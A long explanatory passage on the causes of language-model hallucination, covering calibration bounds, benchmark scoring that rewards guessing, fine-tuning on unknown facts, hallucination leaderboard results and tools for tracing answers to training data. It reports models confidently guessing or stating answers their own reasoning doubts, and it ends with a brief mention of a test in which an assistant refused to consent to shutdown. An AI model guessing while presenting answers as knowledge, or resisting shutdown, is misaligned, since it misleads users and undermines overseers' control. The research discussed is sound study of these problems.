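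A small δ doesn't require a good model, because a model that gives every response the same probability has a δ of zero even though it can't distinguish right responses from wrong ones. The argument also assumes a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. Some of the evidence that real models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. But those tests used the probabilities of the letters A to D, so they didn't measure δ.

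The theorem therefore has little bearing on the models people use. Post-training can raise δ and so remove the guarantee of errors. DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so its answers illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it.

### Counting facts that appear once

The theorem is useful only if something forces the misclassification rate up. Birthdays do this because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary if its correct answer is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions. Knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out Kalai's.

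A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often a model will encounter a birthday it never learned. Suppose a small collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention is about someone new is the share of the ten mentions that are a person's only one, which is two out of ten, or 20%.

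Setting aside each mention in turn and checking whether the other nine include the same person shows why this works. The other nine leave that person out only if the person appears once in the collection, which happens in two of the ten cases. Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is accurate with large samples.

If the next mention is about someone new, the model can't know the date. A calibrated model still gives one about as often as the training text does, and a random date is almost always wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full result, which holds with 99% probability, is:

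err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, and N is the number of training examples. If questions differ in their number of possible errors, |E| is the smallest of those numbers. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum error rate for birthdays is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million. The round figure of 20% is therefore a good approximation only when the training set is very large.

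The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats the birthdays of unseen people as if they were chosen after training, since training can't depend on answers the model never saw. However the classifier labels the possible dates, it is then wrong half the time on average for these people. Doubling their contribution to the overall error rate gives a rate about equal to the share of mentions that concern unseen people.

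The bound uses facts seen once only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. It does not imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses only on the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the minimum set by the bound. A real model can also forget facts it has seen, and would then do worse.

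Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so s is near zero and the formula gives no minimum. The bound is also low for spelling, because spelling follows patterns a model can learn from other words. The model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen, so its misclassification rate is low.

### The earlier calibration result

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example of an arbitrary fact was a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it generates.

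"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration over the facts in a text instead of its tokens. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated on words, but hallucination was not a major problem for them because they produced mostly gibberish.

The 2023 version leaves out questions and abstentions, and its bound is weak for birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that is 82 percentage points, so even if half of all birthdays appeared exactly once in the training data, the bound would not imply a minimum hallucination rate. The Nature version subtracts only 2/364, or about half a percentage point. For lunches, which have a vast number of false variants, both corrections are negligible.

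Kalai and Vempala found no comparable reason for a model to invent details in a summary, because a program could compare the summary with its source and remove any invented details. The "$100m (£64m)" in Llama 2's summary therefore needs a different explanation.

### Poor models and bad data

Chat models are notorious for inventing references, which the once-seen explanation does not easily account for. Few paper titles should appear only once in the training data, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat the titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

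In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) compare a language model to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that remembers which items belong to a set but sometimes accepts items that don't. If a model has too little memory to store all the facts exactly, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than abstain or forget facts. In their idealised setting, this holds even with perfect data and optimal training, and they report that experiments on synthetic and real data support it. A model could therefore invent a paper title no matter how often the real titles appeared in its training data.

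A model can also fail on a task that has a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, and other chat models answered as high as 7. These models receive the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than one letter at a time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference in their results comes from the models themselves.

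A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. To be correct, it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has the same input for both. If the prompts are equally common, the lowest error rate it can achieve is 50%, no matter how much text it has seen.

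Errors in the training text are a simpler cause of hallucination. A pretrained model can repeat a popular misconception because many people have written it down, although post-training removes some of these errors. The theorem assumes that the training text is true, so such errors can't explain the hallucination it predicts. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to increase hallucination, but they do not prove it.

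### Does an editor's name count as a rare fact?

Birthdays fit the definition of an arbitrary fact well, but the name of Spektrum's editor fits it poorly. The magazine regularly prints the name, so it probably appears many times on the web. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders can't count how often the name appears in it.

The wrong answers weren't equally likely either, because Freistetter's link with the magazine made his name far more likely than a random German's. The correct answer also changes whenever the magazine changes editors, but the definition allows only one. The once-seen bound would be a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer about the editor of a small newsletter whose name appears on a single web page. For Spektrum, a misleading association or limited memory seems more likely. The theorem gives a minimum error rate over many questions, so it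 can't establish the cause of one wrong answer.

Some other simplifications matter more for chat models in general. The version with prompts assumes that the training data consists of questions and answers, with the same mix of questions that users later ask. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and may mislead some models.

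*Innovation* (2026), which extends the 2023 version, also points out that a "fact" in that version is just a statement that the source of the training text can produce. If the source were Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a true one, such as a correct guess at a birthday Wikipedia doesn't list.

### Experiments on once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of training facts that appeared only once and measured how often models hallucinated. They began with very simple models trained on 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

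The hallucination rate thus rose only half as fast as the share of once-seen facts. This doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration rose too and the formula subtracts it. But Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide rather than strictly checking it, because the size of the effects varied a lot between models and datasets. Some of the errors also came from using a poor model. Their simple models chose each item from the previous item alone, so they could join the first half of one true entry to the second half of another.

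They then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Biographies that appeared only once made up between 15.5% and 99.8% of the data, and the models hallucinated less when that share was lower.

The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. The smallest T5 model became overconfident about the repeated examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. But in the GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right as chat models do, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The bound doesn't predict this difference.

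Even the 40% reduction applies only to biographies that the model wrote without being asked a question. When the model was asked about a particular person, it was about as accurate as before the repetition, while a model with ordinary training kept improving slowly. Repetition seems to make a model write more often about people it knows, which wouldn't help somebody who asks for Kalai's birthday.

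These experiments support the general link between rare facts and hallucination, but only in small models and on artificial data. They also received less independent scrutiny than is ideal. The journal PNAS lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, initials and affiliations that match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

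Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding from their bound that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make that claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a different kind of proof. They treat a language model as a computable function from inputs to outputs and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

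The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, including every stage of their training, and all the questions. Then define the truth so that each model is wrong somewhere:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |
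| Truth | no | yes | no |

The truth for question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the truth for question 2 is the opposite of model 2's, and so on through the infinite list. If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", the truth for each question can differ from the answers of every model up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof by Xu and colleagues is valid, but it defines truth using the models' own answers, and that truth need not resemble any that people care about. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, which is much weaker than showing that a model must be wrong about birthdays. The weakest step is their argument that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. Their examples of hard computations are more convincing. Listing every 20-character string made from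 two letters means writing more than a million strings, and the number doubles with each added character, so a model with limited time will fail at some length.

Kalai and colleagues concede that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that the theorem doesn't apply to models that consult outside sources. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It wouldn't hallucinate, but it would be of little use beyond those questions and sums.

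*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth, the fraction of all valid statements that a program can generate. It proves that for any hallucination rate above zero, there are problems that no program can solve at a lower rate, however small its breadth. These problems are specially constructed, so the result doesn't give a minimum hallucination rate for chat models. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility theorem, about limits on how a model produces an answer.

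Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of Xu and colleagues' theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the eleventh onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users meet an error only once in 1,024 questions on average.

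Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. Failures in practice must then come from the data or the training method. The proof uses a program that stores questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. This requires an impractical amount of data. For questions of up to 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, their formula gives more than 10³⁰ training examples. They note that reasonable assumptions about language would reduce the number, since a model can learn spelling or grammar without seeing every case. Birthdays have no such pattern, so their program would give Kalai's birthday correctly only if the training data contained that question with the right answer.

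## Why tests reward models that guess

Post-training can teach a model to abstain instead of guessing at facts it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason not to do this, because most tests that rank models give credit for a lucky guess and none for abstaining. On OpenAI's website, they illustrate this with the results of two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The results come from the system card, a technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in 2025.

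| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, than GPT-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, it got two more right but also 49 more wrong. OpenAI doesn't state on its page whether the models could search the web.

The table compares different models, so it can't show how much either one would gain by guessing. For the Nature version of their argument, Kalai and colleagues ran the test again through an outside service with default settings. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the plain questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. They then added a note to each question saying that only correct answers would receive credit, so the model should make its best guess. With the note, it got 21.8% right and 76.7%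 wrong, and abstained on 1.5%.

With the note, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100, about 6 of them correctly and 56 incorrectly. Most of its abstentions had been sensible, but giving them up raised its accuracy by more than a third and put it ahead of o4-mini, which scored 20.2% with the same note.

### The break-even point

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

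Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes. There are finitely many plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one, so at least one must have some chance of being right. The proof doesn't cover tests that accept "I don't know" as the right answer to unanswerable questions.

An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is:

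p − L × (1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 3/4, or 75%. Of four answers given at that level of confidence, three earn a point each and the fourth loses three points, so the total is zero.

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing, it pays to answer only above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns this into the other scale, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error. Kalai and colleagues note that India's JEE entrance exam uses such a system and that the American SAT used to. (Their 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives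 3.)

The last two columns apply various penalties to the results in OpenAI's table, per 100 questions:

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence is above | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1 or more, both models score worse than a program that always abstains. This comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told about a penalty.

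### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". Two of these, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams without that option. In SWE-bench, models repair real software and their repairs are tested, so a model that admits it can't fix the problem scores the same as one that submits a broken repair. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, also uses accuracy as its main score.

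The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models also grade some of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

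Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration error of zero.

Ten benchmarks are a small selection, though they include some of the most widely cited. One of the four leaderboards, HELM Capabilities, belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, and in a few of those "I don't know" can be a correct answer. One question in a bias test from the collection is which of two people seen fleeing an explosion, a Christian and a Muslim, probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that one can't know.

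### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift can be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", where the question includes the number of points deducted for an error or awarded for an abstention. They want to add these rubrics to the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

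In February 2026, they used SimpleQA and four models to test whether a given scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the score without this check, followed by an arrow and the score with it.

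| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

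With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns also give the error rates. For GPT-5, the check reduced errors from 44% to 14% of all questions, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

The experiment supports using penalties more strongly than it supports telling models about them. In the second column, the penalty is hidden from the models, and the check still scores higher every time. The small gains in the third column come from a different procedure. The instructions there forbid abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers, which may raise accuracy but doesn't involve abstention.

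The models adjusted to the scoring when the question stated it, which is the better evidence for open rubrics. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues used confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the stated scoring made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% confident.

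### Do leaderboards shape training?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that leaderboards influence training. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The Nature paper claims that developers in effect optimise test scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. As evidence, it notes that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the ten benchmarks. This shows that companies advertise their scores, but it doesn't show that the scores changed how they trained their models.

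GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer much more often than o4-mini and scored lower on plain SimpleQA accuracy. Developers can also use any scoring they like in their own training, however public leaderboards score models. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that accuracy scores slow the adoption of methods like the consistency check by making them look bad.

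Much post-training uses a reward model, a program that scores the chat model's answers, and an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward model gives higher scores to long and confident answers, training will move the chat model towards detailed fabrication. This route is more direct because the scores are used to change the chat model's weights, so the argument does not depend on developers trying to rank well on a leaderboard.

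Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. A model could learn to be careful whenever a question mentions penalties and still guess in everyday chat. One added note cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%, so good behaviour under one instruction is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated but well-chosen penalties could measure whether a model judges the seriousness of an error for itself. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained provides no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

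Penalties deter only guesses that the model is unsure about. If ChatGPT had given Florian Freistetter's name a probability of 90%, answering would have been the best choice even with a penalty of 3. The errors that Cheang and colleagues call associated, which look like genuine recall inside the model, are likely to persist under this kind of scoring.

Some evaluators have since started to penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The company behind AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors, added the test to its main composite index and dropped MMLU-Pro.

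### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also lead a model to make more false claims for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. Part of post-training is fine-tuning on example questions with good answers. If an example contains a fact that the model never learned in pretraining, fine-tuning pushes the model to state something it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages the model to make things up.

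Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on PaLM 2, an older Google model. To establish what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

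The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has already learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known facts and none of the unknown ones. The accuracy drops to 36.4% when the model has learned both halves.

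The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy of PaLM 2 only on unknown facts until it could reproduce all of them. This copy scored 55.8% on questions that the original model had answered correctly with every set of examples, compared with 95.6% when they stopped the same training early. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also avoided most of the harm.

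This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model worse at using what it knows, at least for one model and short factual questions. It is weaker evidence about guessing, because the results measure accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that suggests a mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, the tokens of that fact's answer also become more probable in unrelated contexts, where they are wrong.

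### Training models to reason

Developers train many recent models to write out their reasoning before they answer, often by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The model attempts a problem, such as a sum, and a program checks the final answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, the model can get a reward only by answering, even if it has to guess. Leaderboards that score answers this way favor guessing too, but in training the algorithm uses the score to change the model itself.

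*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others omit essential information, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The team also removed the information needed to solve standard maths and science problems, leaving only the final question.

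The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for the missing information or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Scores ranged from nearly zero on a set of medical cases to nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than small ones. A small Llama model graded the answers and matched human judgments on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

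To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where such training raises accuracy, and often invented information missing from the questions. They often gave a definite final answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt.

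Both of those models learned to reason from written examples, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 allows that test because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning and training on people's preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. But on questions with missing information, abstention dropped sharply earlier, during fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included few such questions.

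Raising the thinking budget of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. More reasoning effort had mixed effects with OpenAI's o1. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem has no solution, yet the models fail to abstain. The commit-abstain experiments showed a similar gap between internal signals and answers.

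An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. Reasoning doesn't have to increase false claims; OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates can't be applied to current ones, but the risk remains wherever training rewards only right answers.

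### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The latest independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which a program wrote from authoritative sources. The models had no web search or other tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. A grading model sorted the replies into right, partly right, wrong and abstained. On a question that required the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, for example, "24.8" was right, "25" partly right and "28.0" wrong.

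The test produces three scores:

- Accuracy = right / all questions
- Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + abstained)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, is equivalent to a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right, not the share of its answers that are false.

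In results from 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions (81% of the 61% it did not get right), and Haiku on about 22%. Leaving out partly right replies, 44% of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, compared with 42% of Haiku's. Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate because it abstained more, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right.

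A model can get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's site was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. The net score has a similar weakness. A program that always abstained would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Scores have improved a lot since then:

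| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| October 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

Soon after the launch, Gemini 3 Pro raised the best net score to 13, but only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the April figures from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but a net score of only 20. It must have answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 86%.

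Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly. These October results are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, and developers could in principle train on them, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were almost the same.

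The published scores for Carbon and Fable 5.1 are enough to work out roughly how each model's replies were distributed:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher once errors carry a substantial penalty. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. Carbon's lead therefore reflects more reliable answers as well as more abstentions, unlike Haiku's low hallucination rate in 2025.

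## Tracing a false answer to the training data

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience count wrong answers without tracing them to a cause. AtMan looks for causes only in the prompt, which did not contain the name "Freistetter". Finding out where the name came from requires searching the model's training data. Some tools search it for passages that match the answer, and others estimate how much each document changed the weights in a way that made the answer more likely. The two kinds of tool often return different documents, because the documents that contain an answer are not always the ones that most influenced the model to give it.

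### Matching an answer against trillions of tokens

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all of this data, including the post-training examples, for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, the data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

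The search is fast because Ai2 built an index in advance that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats this with that half. About 40 steps are enough. If the phrase isn't in the data, the search ends at the place in the list where it would have been. The text that shares the longest opening with the phrase is next to that place, so the same search finds it too.

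OLMoTrace uses this index in five steps:

1. Find the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. Drop matches that lie inside a longer one, cut a word in half or run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches into a single highlight.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

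The program measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in a match. Suppose each word of "at that time" is a single token that makes up 1% of the data, while "Florian" and "Freistetter" are single tokens that each make up a millionth. The product is one in a million for the phrase and one in a trillion for the name, so the name counts as rarer even though it has fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. The steps took 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o judged the top document relevant for only 63% of the answers. "Relevant" here means that the document is on the right topic, not that it is accurate.

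### A false date and its probable source

*Going beyond open data*, Ai2's April 2025 post announcing OLMoTrace, describes a false answer from an OLMo model with 13 billion weights. The answer gave the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ends in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the answer's wording in post-training examples, and Ai2 then removed material with cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-weight model. The post-training data makes up less than 0.04% of the larger model's training tokens, so a search of web pages alone could easily miss such a source.

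Ai2 claims only that the model may have learned the date from these examples. A stronger test would be to train the same model without those examples and ask it the same question. The post doesn't report such a test, or whether the 32-billion-parameter model gave the right date.

Jiacheng Liu, who led the project, told GeekWire that some false claims go back to documents with errors. His colleague Hanna Hajishirzi said, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." The paper tells users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

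An arithmetic example shows why that caution is necessary. Anthropic had traced the internal steps by which Claude adds 36 and 59. Ai2 found the sum several times in its own training data, with the answer, 95, and GeekWire suggested that the model had probably repeated it. But a model that has learned to add would also answer 95. The match shows that a model trained on such data could have copied the answer, but not that Claude did.

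### The influence of one document

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this old statistical technique to models with up to 52 billion weights. It uses the loss, another name for the penalty in pretraining, and the gradient, which lists how fast the loss on a text rises as each weight increases. The formula is:

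change in loss on the answer ≈ −(1 / N) × g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

N is the number of training documents, and each g is the gradient for the corresponding text. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes when each weight changes. A large value in H means that the other documents strongly constrain a weight, so adding another copy of this document changes it less.

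If the model had a single weight, every term in the formula would be an ordinary number. Suppose N is 1,000, H is 4, the document's gradient is −3 and the answer's is −2. Dividing −3 by 4 gives −0.75, multiplying by −2 gives 1.5, and multiplying by −1/1,000 gives −0.0015. The loss falls, so the document makes the answer about 0.15% more likely. If the two gradients had opposite signs, the document would make the answer less likely.

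Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 52 billion weights has an H with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H with two much smaller tables. They also left out the attention weights. They had to compute a separate gradient for every candidate document, so they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

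More fundamentally, the formula assumes that training has found the best possible weights, but developers stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues use a version that estimates the effect of a small adjustment around the final weights. They concede that influence functions have been poor at predicting the real effect of adding or removing data in neural networks, and that they did not test how well their version captures what happens in training.

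Their results still help show where to look. Influence was spread over many passages. In one test, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the passage that most influenced this answer came from a novel in which a spaceship's crew are about to leave the computer Hal behind. The passage shared few words with the answer, so a word-for-word search would have missed it. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were unrelated to its subject.

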